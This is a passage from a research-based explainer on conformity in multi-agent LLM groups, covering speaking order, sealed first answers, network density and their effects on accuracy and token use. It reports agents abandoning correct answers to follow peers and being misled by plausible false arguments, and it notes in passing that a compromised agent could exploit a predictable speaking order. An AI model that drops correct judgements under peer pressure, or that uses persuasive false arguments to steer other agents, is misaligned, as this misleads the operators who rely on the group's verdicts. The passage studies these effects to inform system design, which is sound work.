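Taking turns (round-robin) produced much more agreement overall. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round of nearly 90% of debates. The two models had agreed on 66% of dilemmas without hearing each other, so letting GPT-4.1 hear Claude first removed about 70% of the disagreements. Gemini behaved similarly when it went second. When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma.

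GPT-4.1 almost never changed a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted one that another agent gave first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to measure the two tendencies separately. If GPT-4.1 had given a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving that verdict again were 8.3 times as high, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. If another agent had given a verdict earlier in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it were 9.2 times as high, compared with 5.2 times for Gemini and almost no change for Claude. A model that seems stubborn when agents answer simultaneously may therefore be easily led when they answer in turn, so testing it in one format does little to predict its behavior in the other.

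Hearing another agent's verdict first can reduce agreement. When GPT-4.1 spoke before Claude, about 40% of debates ended in the first round, fewer than when neither had heard the other. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-V3.2's odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved if another agent had just given it. An operator who replaces a model can't assume that the new one will respond to an earlier speaker as the old one did.

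When agents answer simultaneously, more groups end without a decision. Instructions can make this less common. A prompt that gave agreement the same weight as correctness cut the share of debates in which GPT-4.1 and Gemini never agreed from 17.4% to 7.3%, while telling the models to focus on convincing their opponent raised it to 23.9%. But prompting for agreement also encourages conformity, so a group that must always reach a decision may do better to fall back on a vote.

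### How much of the movement is conformity

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' answers may not have followed them, since it might have changed its answer anyway when asked a second time. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using groups of five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects.

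The agents first answered 4,900 questions without seeing each other's work. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw which answers the other four had chosen, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

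Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the bare choices. They count the effect of reasons only where the agent had held firm under both of the other conditions. The 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question, divide as follows:

| What happened | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
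|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 23.5% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Switched to a peer's answer after seeing bare choices | 18.5% | 30.7% | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Switched to a peer's answer only after seeing reasons | 9.4% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 35.9% |
| Other changes | 2.8% | | | |
| No change in any condition | 32.4% | | | |

Agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing their peers' choices without their arguments, but only 960 of those changes (39%) meet the stricter definition of conformity. Still, 29% of the agents that were stable on their own switched to a peer's answer without seeing any argument for it.

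The bare-choice condition resembles following for acceptance, and the reasons condition resembles following for information, but only loosely. Four colleagues' choices are evidence even without reasons, as the cascade calculation shows, so an agent that switches after seeing them may be weighing that evidence sensibly.

How often an agent changes its answer without hearing from peers also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of answers when asked to "answer again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". To measure how much agents in a group influence each other, an operator therefore needs a control run with the same follow-up prompt and no messages from peers.

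### When discussion corrects errors and when it spreads them

The best argument for letting agents exchange views is that a right answer can be easier to defend than a wrong one. An experiment by Hao and colleagues supports this, provided somebody in the group has the right answer. They compared agents whose answers had been stable on their own, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw reasons, those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 40.4% of the time, while those that were right switched to a wrong answer 32.1% of the time.

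Of the stable agents that were wrong, though, 49% had no correct peer who could correct them, and only 11% faced a majority of correct peers. A lone correct peer also helps little if agents share only their choices. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues took agents that had started out wrong and varied how many of their four peers gave the right answer. With no correct peer, 5.6% of the agents ended up right, compared with 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

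Giving reasons can make a lone agent more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. Hao and colleagues showed agents a single peer's wrong answer to questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% when it came with a plausible false argument. The arguments also raised adoption in two other models on the same questions, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are higher than an ordinary discussion would produce because of how the questions were chosen.

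Reading each other's reasoning made the group's majority vote no more accurate overall than having each agent reconsider alone. The vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at first, and on 77.4% after either kind of second look. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 majority votes from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. Together with the earlier comparison in which a vote beat a two-round debate, this is a fairly strong case against routine discussion among copies of one model that have all read the same material.

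Telling agents to resist their peers doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers. The prompt reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points, but it also reduced helpful ones by 2.1 points, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

The case for letting agents hear from each other before answering is much stronger when they hold different information. In the hospital experiment by Wang and colleagues, where each agent had read a different part of the patient's record, speaking in a fixed order gave better predictions than answering simultaneously. An agent that has seen only the medication list has little basis for a judgment about discharge, and its guess may be less useful than one made after hearing what the others found. Agents in such a group could still write down their own findings before reading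 anyone else's, then pool them before making a judgment.

### Sealing the first answer

A sealed first answer is one that an agent submits before receiving any other agent's output. The software stores each answer with its supporting evidence and releases them all together. The agents may then discuss the answers, but the originals stay on record.

Sealing the answers prevents a cascade in the first round and makes dissenters easier to find. When a majority of five independent reviewers is wrong, exactly two are right in 81% of cases. With sealing, those two see that they agree as soon as the software releases the answers. In Asch's experiments, having one such partner removed most of the majority's influence. If the reviewers answer one after another, the first of the two may give in before the second answers.

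The record of first answers shows whether a 5–0 approval began as 5–0 or as 3–2, which the final messages alone may not reveal. It also lets an operator notice when discussions always settle on one model's answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after an initial disagreement on 290 of the 1,000 moral dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six dilemmas in total. So at least 284 of those agreements settled on GPT-4.1's first verdict, even though both models had first answered independently. Sealing keeps only the first answers independent, so an agent that rarely changes its answer can still dominate the discussion that follows.

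By the token figures worked out earlier, having agents answer separately and then vote uses a third fewer tokens than one round-robin cycle. A full second round of debate triples token use, but the group can reserve it for disputed cases, and the GPT-4o agents disagreed on only 21% of their questions. However, with debate limited to disputes, the agents never discuss questions on which every copy of a model makes the same mistake, so unanimous approval of a risky change still needs some other check, such as a test or a different model.

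When reviewers must answer one after another, hiding the earlier verdicts from even one of them helps. Suppose the first three have all said "safe" and a cascade has begun. If the fourth says "unsafe" without having heard them, and the fifth knows this, the odds in favour of "safe" drop from about 3:1 to about 1.3:1. The fifth reviewer's own reading then decides its verdict again.

Sealing fails if an answer leaks through one of the hidden links described earlier. For example, if a reviewer writes its draft to a shared folder, other agents can read it even while the software is holding back the reviewer's message. Each agent therefore needs a private workspace until all the answers are in.

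For a group like the release reviewers, who all read the same change, a sensible default is to keep the first verdicts hidden until every agent has submitted one, then vote, and open a discussion only if the verdicts differ. An agent that then wants to change its verdict should have to cite evidence the others can check. For example, the reviewer who found the broken login test could withdraw its objection after someone reran the test and it passed, but not merely because four colleagues had approved the release.

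## Choosing who speaks first and who speaks last

If reviewers' sealed verdicts differ and they go on to discuss them, one of them still has to speak first, as in any group whose agents talk in turn. On questions with a right answer, the first speaker usually has more influence than the last. That advantage can disappear or reverse when agents bargain, or when the software changes only the order in which it displays their messages.

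### A strong agent first or last

The most direct test comes from *When Order Matters*, which used groups of three agents, one running a stronger model and two running a weaker one. Across the ten pairings tested, the strong model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weak models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. Each group answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the group's. The strong agent spoke either before both weak agents or after both.

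Only the first message in such a debate comes from an agent that hasn't read anyone else's answer, so the experimenters also had each model answer every question alone. They measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when alone and the group chose one of those two answers, which was about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the group chose its answer, and the weak side's influence is the rest. For example, if the models disagree on 40 questions and the group chooses the strong model's answer on 27, the weak model's on 9 and a third answer on 4, the strong agent's influence is 27 out of 36, or 75%.

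| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent last | Influence, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 63.15% | 82.21% | 73.90% | 75.00% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 53.63% | 74.75% | 58.59% | 60.71% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 45.23% | 81.06% | 49.30% | 53.95% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 73.32% | 81.35% | 83.95% | 85.45% |
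| Average | 58.83% | 79.84% | 66.43% | 68.78% |

Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 30 of them, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. Order mattered most on SuperGPQA, where the groups scored lowest, and least on AQuA-RAT, where they scored highest. When one agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and two ran the smaller Flash-Lite, the Flash agent's influence on SuperGPQA was 22% if it spoke last and 80% if it spoke first.

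A bigger lead in ability partly offsets the disadvantage of speaking late. Working alone, the strong model scored an average of 21 points higher than the weak one. For each additional point of lead, the influence gained by speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points. Extending the fitted lines to sides of equal ability would give a lone agent 69% influence if it spoke first and 40% if it spoke last. This extrapolation suggests that order could matter even more in a group with no clear expert.

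### Why accuracy moved so much less than influence

Influence rose nine times as much as accuracy. Much of the difference arises because influence is a share of the disputed questions, while accuracy is a share of all questions. With 45% of questions in dispute, a 21-point rise in influence changes the group's answer on only about 9.5% of all questions. Switching to the strong model's answer raises accuracy when the strong model is right, lowers it when the weak model is right, and has no effect when both are wrong.

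The strong models scored 62.32% alone and the weak models 41.29%. That gap comes entirely from questions on which they disagree, so the strong model must be right about 47 percentage points more often on those questions. If speaking order had changed the outcome of typical disagreements, accuracy would have risen by 47% of 9.5 points, or about 4.4 points, but it rose by 2.34. The estimate is rough because the 45% leaves out debates that ended on a third answer.

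The rest of the shortfall suggests that speaking order mainly decided disputes where the strong model had a smaller advantage. Speaking first may matter more to an unsure agent than to one with a good argument, which may win from any position. Some of the shortfall could also come from questions the influence measure doesn't cover, such as those where both models started with the same wrong answer.

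The weak agents also contributed something, since the groups beat the strong model alone by four points even when the strong agent spoke last. But this gain is weak evidence for using debate at all, because a debate takes twelve messages and the experiment did not compare it with a method using equal compute, such as several separate answers from the strong model.

On the same figures, a group that collected sealed answers and took a simple majority vote would be right only about 41% of the time, because two copies of the weak model would usually give the same answer and outvote the strong agent. A group of agents of unequal ability needs a different decision rule, such as a weighted vote or a final say for the strong agent.

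### Making the strong agent less agreeable

One question in the experiment was how engineers choose the dimensions of a shaft key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two Flash-Lite agents that had both chosen the thickness of the key, it chose thickness too and never mentioned its own answer. All three agents kept the wrong answer to the end.

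The experimenters then told the strong agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". They call this low agreeableness, after one of the Big Five personality traits. With that prompt, the strong agent kept its answer, the diameter of the shaft, and both weak agents adopted that answer in the second round.

The table gives the average effect of such prompts when the strong agent spoke last, compared with no personality prompt.

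| Prompt | Change in strong agent's influence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered 45% of the influence and 70% of the accuracy lost by having it speak last. Also making the weak agents more agreeable increased the strong agent's influence further but halved the gain in accuracy, presumably because the weak agents then gave up some right answers. Prompts for extraversion, another of the five traits, mainly changed how much the agents wrote.

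Hao and colleagues tested a similar prompt and it did not help, but they gave it to the agents most likely to switch, whereas here it went to an agent known to be more accurate than the others. An operator who can't tell which agent is more accurate has less reason to expect the prompt to help.

Whether the remedy works may also depend on the prompt's wording. The experimenters tried a simpler prompt, which only told the agent to assume low agreeableness, on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The strong agent's influence was 82.7% with this prompt and 80.4% for the same pairing without one, while accuracy was 74.2% and 74.4%, respectively.

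The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from position itself. A strong agent that speaks last reads two messages that usually agree, whereas when the strong agent speaks first, the weak agent after it reads only one. Speaking last therefore also exposes the strong agent to pressure from a majority, and the experiment never placed it in the middle. The prompts also asked for very brief explanations, which gave a late speaker little space to persuade the others. All the tasks were multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to planning or writing code.

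Having agents answer separately before a discussion doesn't remove the advantage of opening it. In an older experiment, *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) had two models separately judge which of two answers to a question was better, then discuss their verdicts. When the models disagreed, the one that opened the discussion rarely changed its verdict. GPT-4 never did so as the opener, and Claude did so in only two discussions, both with GPT-3.5.

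But letting the stronger model open did not always give better results. When GPT-4 discussed 140 questions with Claude, the pair agreed with human judges 74.3% of the time if GPT-4 opened and 72.9% if Claude did. When GPT-4 was paired with the weaker GPT-3.5, agreement was 71.4% if GPT-4 opened and 75.0% if GPT-3.5 did. The second difference is only about five questions, so it is a reason to be cautious about always putting the strongest agent first, but it doesn't justify always putting the weaker one first.

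### When speaking later helps

In *AI Tour Meeting*, three agents planned a trip together. Any agent could propose an itinerary on its turn, and the others then voted on it. When the agents' preferences were mixed or in conflict, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. Speaking order made little difference to whether a proposal was accepted when the agents wanted similar things.

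The likely reason is that later speakers had seen earlier proposals and votes, so they knew more about what the others would accept. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for input, while later speakers could often succeed without asking. This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't test it by hiding earlier votes from some later speakers. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that later speakers got more of what they wanted, since they may have won votes by giving more away.

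The agent that speaks first can give away more private information than later speakers, and the final decision doesn't show this. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI assistants separate private calendars and had three at a time agree on a meeting slot. After each meeting, the experimenters asked every agent how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted the changes that brought those beliefs closer to the truth. By this measure, first speakers gave away 4.71 slots' worth of private information above a set allowance, compared with 3.78 for later speakers. The first speaker has to suggest slots or rule them out before it knows how much the others will reveal.

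Speaking first made almost no difference to how much an agent's own user was inconvenienced. Avoidable disruption to the user's calendar averaged 1.84 cost units for first speakers and 1.86 for later speakers. These averages don't show whether the group would have found a better schedule with a different first speaker.

The effect of speaking order can fade during an open-ended argument. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate in all six orders, with opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. Order significantly affected the agents' average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents began further to the right if the Republican spoke first and further to the left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements,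 attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

These debates used small models, and another small model scored the attitudes, so the evidence is limited. The fading would fit the pull towards a model's preferred position seen in the averaging experiments. The political agents also had assigned loyalties that kept them arguing, whereas agents answering a multiple-choice question can all settle on one option and then have no reason to reopen the question. In a pilot for *When Order Matters*, unanimous agreement rose sharply in the first few rounds and had largely levelled off by the fourth.

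### Order of writing and order of display

Software can change the order in which agents write messages, or only the order in which agents read them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the reading order. Ten agents first answered a question separately. Each then read all the answers in a set order and answered again. Agents gave more weight to answers near the end of the list, whether right or wrong.

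Putting the right answers last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.2% to 64.0% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. In another test, Zhang and colleagues listed 40 right answers followed by wrong ones. Twenty wrong answers were enough for a 50% change in the outcome.

Putting the right answers last requires knowing which ones are right, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. On the logic puzzles, this raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 76.0% to 85.2%, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote without discussion. This order also strengthens the existing majority, even when it is wrong.

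The order in which agents write and the order in which their answers are displayed can have opposite effects. An agent that writes first can influence every later agent. If the second agent repeats its answer, the third reads two messages in favour of it, as in an information cascade. When the answers already exist and only their order on the page changes, no answer can influence another, and those placed last have the advantage.

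In *When Order Matters*, the last speaker in one round wrote the most recent message that the first speaker read in the next. If recent messages carry extra weight, speaking last should have helped the strong agent. It still lost influence, which suggests that shaping the early messages mattered more than having the most recent one. The comparison is indirect, because the two experiments used mostly different models, group sizes and questions. A firmer test would be to record a debate and show the same messages to fresh agents in several orders.

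Agents also use earlier messages differently depending on the task, which is the second part of the explanation. On a factual question, an earlier answer is evidence about the truth, and a later agent can adopt it. In a negotiation, an earlier proposal reveals what its author wants, and a later speaker can use that to make a better offer. The travel experiment supports this account, but it is a single experiment with one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The debates about moral dilemmas also showed that models differ in how readily they follow an earlier speaker.

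Bargaining doesn't always favour later speakers, either. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, AI shoppers received offers from AI sellers. The shoppers favoured the first offer so strongly that replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A shopper that accepts the first offer can't compare it with later ones. The travel planners, by contrast, kept going after a proposal failed or passed, until everyone was satisfied. So whether an early proposal can end the process matters as much as whether the agents are bargaining.

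### First speakers in human groups

Psychologists call the first person to argue for a particular choice the first advocate. *Group discussion and first advocacy effects* (Weisband, 1992) studied first advocates in groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer. *When Order Matters* cites the study for the view that a human team's decision can depend more on who speaks first than on who has the best information.

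In human groups, the effect of speaking first is hard to separate from the reasons someone spoke first. One experiment used groups of four in which one member had higher status than the others. In face-to-face meetings, the high-status member was more often the first advocate, and first advocates had more influence than later ones. When the same groups made comparable decisions by email, high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate, and influence became more equal. The first advocate's influence in the meetings could therefore have come partly from status.

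In mock-jury experiments in the late 1980s, the psychologist James Davis and colleagues found that the order of a public poll could sway jurors who voted later. Round-robin agent groups resemble those juries because the software sets the order. Other groups let the agents choose. In *AI Tour Meeting*, for example, either the current speaker or a facilitator picks the next speaker, depending on the rule, and agents can pass. When a group uses such rules, a reviewer should check whether the same agent keeps speaking first.

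### Rotating, randomising, ranking or hiding the order

Rotating the first turn from one task to the next uses no extra tokens and gives every agent an equal share of the advantage of speaking first. It also spreads the loss of privacy that Zou and colleagues measured. But each decision still depends on which agent spoke first. In the three-agent groups, alternating the strong agent between first and last place would have given an accuracy of about 67.6%, halfway between the two fixed orders. Rotating between rounds of a single discussion has less effect, because by the second round every agent has read the first speaker's answer.

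An operator can test whether order affects a particular decision by running the whole discussion several times from scratch, changing the order each time. Five reviewers have 120 possible orders, but five runs are enough to put each reviewer in each position once. By the earlier token estimates, five round-robin cycles use 75,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for five separate answers and a vote. The extra tokens could be worthwhile for a risky release. If the verdict changes with the order, the discussion alone can't settle the question, and the operator should look for better evidence, such as another test.

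Random order gives the same long-run balance as rotation and is harder to exploit, since a compromised agent can't predict when it will speak first. But runs are harder to repeat unless the software records the order. In the hospital experiment, random turn-taking was much less accurate than a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between fixed and random display, but the agents' answers remained more spread out under random display. Randomising is therefore safer across many independent tasks than within a discussion that relies on a logical sequence.

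Putting the best agent first makes sense when the question is factual and the operator has measured which agent is most accurate on similar questions, though the gain is modest. In the three-agent groups, an operator who picked the stronger model correctly 80% of the time would have reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 67.6% from a coin toss. The main drawback is that the first agent's mistakes also become more influential, as would any false claims it made if an attacker had compromised it. Where an error could do serious harm, one agent should check the answer without having read the discussion.

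The best-informed agent is not always the most capable one. If each reviewer has read a different file, the one with the most relevant file could go first, but the others may then leave out findings that don't fit its account, so they should write down their findings before it speaks. When agents have conflicting preferences, the first speaker should ask for everyone's requirements before making a proposal, as the successful first speakers did in the travel meetings. This takes an extra exchange and may reveal information that users would rather keep private.

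Hiding the order means removing speaker numbers and times, and showing each reader the same messages in a different shuffled order. This spreads the advantage of appearing last across the messages. It also makes replies harder to follow, because an objection may appear before the claim it answers. Shuffling can also cost more, since many model providers charge less when an input starts with the same text as an earlier one. Shuffling works best on a batch of answers that agents wrote separately. In a sequential debate, it can't recover an answer that an agent dropped before writing anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the diameter of the shaft this way, and a sealed first answer would have recorded it.

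## Choosing how many others each agent hears

Once reviewers start discussing their answers, each can read messages from two colleagues, from four, or from everyone. A network's density is the share of possible links it uses. Adding links speeds up agreement but reduces independence, because agents that read the same messages tend to change their answers in the same direction at the same time.

Sparse links delay this loss of independence but do not prevent it. In a ring where each agent hears the neighbour on either side, an agent's answer can reflect three starting answers after one round, five after two and seven after three. A starting answer takes ten rounds to reach everyone in a ring of 21 agents, but only two in a ring of five. A ring therefore preserves some independence among the five release reviewers for only one round longer than a broadcast.

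Density also affects whether agents make mistakes separately or together. Suppose seven agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, both neighbours are wrong 9% of the time. In a complete graph, where each agent has six, at least four are wrong 7% of the time. The risk to one agent is similar, but a wrong pair in the ring outnumbers only the agent between them, while nearly every agent in the complete graph faces the same wrong majority in the same round. Adding links can therefore make group errors rarer but a larger share of them unanimous.

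### Seven agents with two to six neighbours

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined in the first half of 2025. All agents in a group ran the same model, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent gave a verdict of true or false, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short justification. In each later round, it read its neighbours' reports from the previous round and answered again, until all seven agreed or ten rounds had passed.

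In most conditions, a formula set each agent's new verdict. The software calculated a score for agent *i*:

*s*ᵢ = [*α* *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ] / [*α* *p*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ]

Here *y* is 1 for a verdict of "false" and 0 for "true", *p* is the stated confidence, and the sums run over the agent's neighbours. The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A score of at least 0.5 became a verdict of "false". The rule resembles DeGroot's averaging, except that it weights views by confidence and rounds the result to a verdict each time.

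The self-weight *α* sets how much an agent's own verdict counts relative to each neighbour's, so the agent's share of the total weight shrinks as neighbours are added. At a self-weight of 0.75 and with equal confidence, an agent's own verdict counts three times as much as one neighbour's. Two neighbours can never outvote the agent, but five neighbours out of six can. Adding links in this experiment therefore also made the agents rely less on their own verdicts.

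The results for GPT-4o, with a self-weight of 0.75 and with no weights at all, were:

| Neighbours | Agent's own share at 0.75 | Accuracy at 0.75 | Rounds to consensus at 0.75 | Accuracy, no weights | Rounds to consensus, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 5.1 | 71% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 4.7 | 73% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 43% | 83% | 4.1 | 74% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 38% | 84% | 3.5 | 75% | 5.2 |
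| 6 | 33% | 85% | 3.4 | 76% | 5.0 |

Increasing each agent's neighbours from two to six raised accuracy by two to nine points and sped up consensus in all 18 combinations of model and weight setting. Han and colleagues say only that standard errors were below 0.09, a bound too loose to judge any one difference, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

The condition without weights is the closest to ordinary discussion because agents updated their verdicts from the text alone. Four extra neighbours still added five points for each of the three models, so the benefit of density did not depend on the formula. But the formula helped GPT-4o more, adding eight or nine points at every density. A single GPT-4o answer was right 70% of the time, and discussion without weights with two neighbours raised that by only one point. Han and colleagues give no score for a simple vote among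 seven separate answers, so we can't tell from their results whether discussion was better than voting.

Neighbours' written reports also influenced agents when the formula gave those neighbours no weight. At a self-weight of 1, which Han and colleagues call fully independent, GPT-4o groups still reached consensus in 5.0 rounds with two neighbours and 2.9 with six. Agents had read their neighbours' reports before restating their verdicts, so they were not independent. At a self-weight of 0, consensus took longer (6.4 rounds with two neighbours and 5.8 with six), possibly because agents that ignore their own verdicts can keep swapping positions with their neighbours.

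### How strong the evidence for confident errors is

Han and colleagues warn that dense networks are more prone to "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which a group converges on an error with high confidence. Dense networks could have this problem and still be more accurate on average, but the paper has much less evidence for the cascades than for the higher accuracy. Han and colleagues chart GPT-4o's errors by density and self-weight, and report more high-confidence errors with more links and lower self-weights. In the text, they don't say how large the increase is or how often a unanimous verdict was wrong. Someone relying on the group would most need the second figure.

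In one example, seven agents in a complete graph judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four agents began with the right verdict, at confidences of 0.59 to 0.63, and three with the wrong one, at 0.55 to 0.58. Some of those three suggested that spiders might shelter near large objects. By the third round, all seven called the claim true, with confidences of 0.71 to 0.80.

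The formula alone could not have produced that result. With those starting verdicts, the formula keeps every right agent right at any self-weight, and at a self-weight of 0.5 or below it makes all seven agents right after one round. Some of the right agents must therefore have changed their minds after reading the explanation about shelter. Hao and colleagues also found that a plausible false argument persuades more agents than a wrong answer given without an argument.

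In another example, seven agents in a ring also started with four right and three wrong, and all seven reached the right verdict by the third round. The two groups judged different claims, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra links caused the error.

### Replacing the neighbours with a hub

Han and colleagues also tested a star, in which six agents reported once to a hub and the hub's verdict became the group's. With GPT-4o, the hub was right on 69% of claims at a self-weight of 0, 82% at 0.75 and 77% at 1, compared with 71% without weights. The 82% came from a single update by the hub, and was three points higher than the accuracy after several rounds in the sparsest ring and three points lower than after several rounds in the complete graph.

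The model used for the hub, the agent that combines the others' reports, mattered more than the strength of the agents around it. When a mix of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents reported to the hub, a GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77%. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with the other GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time, but with the more accurate GPT-4o agents only 69% of the time. Adding better agents is of limited use if the hub favours answers like its own.

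### Two visible peers or nine

Hearing more peers did not improve accuracy in a test with smaller models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers over two further rounds and then voted. Each agent read the answers, confidence and shortened reasoning of two, four or nine randomly chosen peers. In the control condition, the agents revised the same number of times without seeing each other's responses, then voted. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and on hard multiple-choice questions.

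| Measure | Two peers | Four peers | Nine peers | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: accuracy of the vote | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic: agents giving the most common answer | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Arithmetic: tokens per problem | 8,251 | 11,134 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Multiple choice: accuracy of the vote | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice: agents giving the most common answer | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
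| Multiple choice: at least one agent right | 83.0% | 77.4% | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| Multiple choice: tokens per problem | 7,854 | 10,316 | 17,401 | 6,170 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna measure conformity as the rate at which agents adopt their peers' most common answer. When agents saw two peers' answers, the rate was 69% on arithmetic and 77% on multiple choice. When they saw nine, it was 73% and 86%. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that even minimal contact produces strong conformity.

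That measure probably overstates the effect of peers. In a further control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, and the measure still gave about 25% on the four-option questions and 1% on arithmetic. Answers would match by chance at roughly those rates, which suggests that the measure counts agents that already held the common answer. On the multiple-choice questions, an average of 87% of a group's agents gave the same answer before reading anyone else's.

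The effect of adding peers looks more gradual when each group's agreement is compared with that of agents revising alone. On arithmetic, two peers raised agreement by about five points and nine peers by about ten. On multiple choice, two peers made no difference and nine raised agreement by eight points. But the multiple-choice vote was no more accurate with nine peers than with two, and fewer groups still contained any agent with the right answer. An operator who checks minority answers as well as the vote would therefore find the right answer less often.

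Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, agents that debated with nine peers scored lower than agents that revised alone in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in at least three. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. In a preliminary arithmetic test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 58.6% after debate and 63.0% after revising alone. By the last round of debate, 96.5% of the larger model's agents agreed.

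Some of the damage that debate appears to do comes from cut-off replies rather than conformity. Reading peers' replies led Ministral-3-8B to write longer ones. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82% of its final multiple-choice replies in debate lacked a usable answer, mostly because they hit the limit. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut its disadvantage in debate from 26 points to three. Anyone adding links between agents should check for cut-off replies before blaming the agents' judgement.

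The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and stopping rules, so we can't tell why density improved accuracy in one and not the other. The stopping rules do explain why density affected token use differently. Han and colleagues' groups stopped as soon as they agreed, so GPT-4o used slightly fewer tokens with six neighbours than with two. Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups always ran for three rounds, so each extra peer increased token use.

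### What happens as the group grows

In a broadcast, adding an agent also adds a voice that every other agent hears. More voices on one side don't necessarily make it more persuasive. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a neutral GPT-4o agent pick the most persuasive of three debaters, two on one side and one on the other. When the debaters were equally strong, it picked someone from the larger side 58–72% of the time. Picking at random would have given 67%, so this is weak evidence that a larger side is more persuasive. Model strength had a clearer effect, with a single strong model beating two weaker ones 58–66% of the time.

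Numbers matter more when agents see a tally and have no reasons to weigh. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary options at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. *Science Advances* published a later version of the study in 2026. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing the first option followed one formula:

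*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

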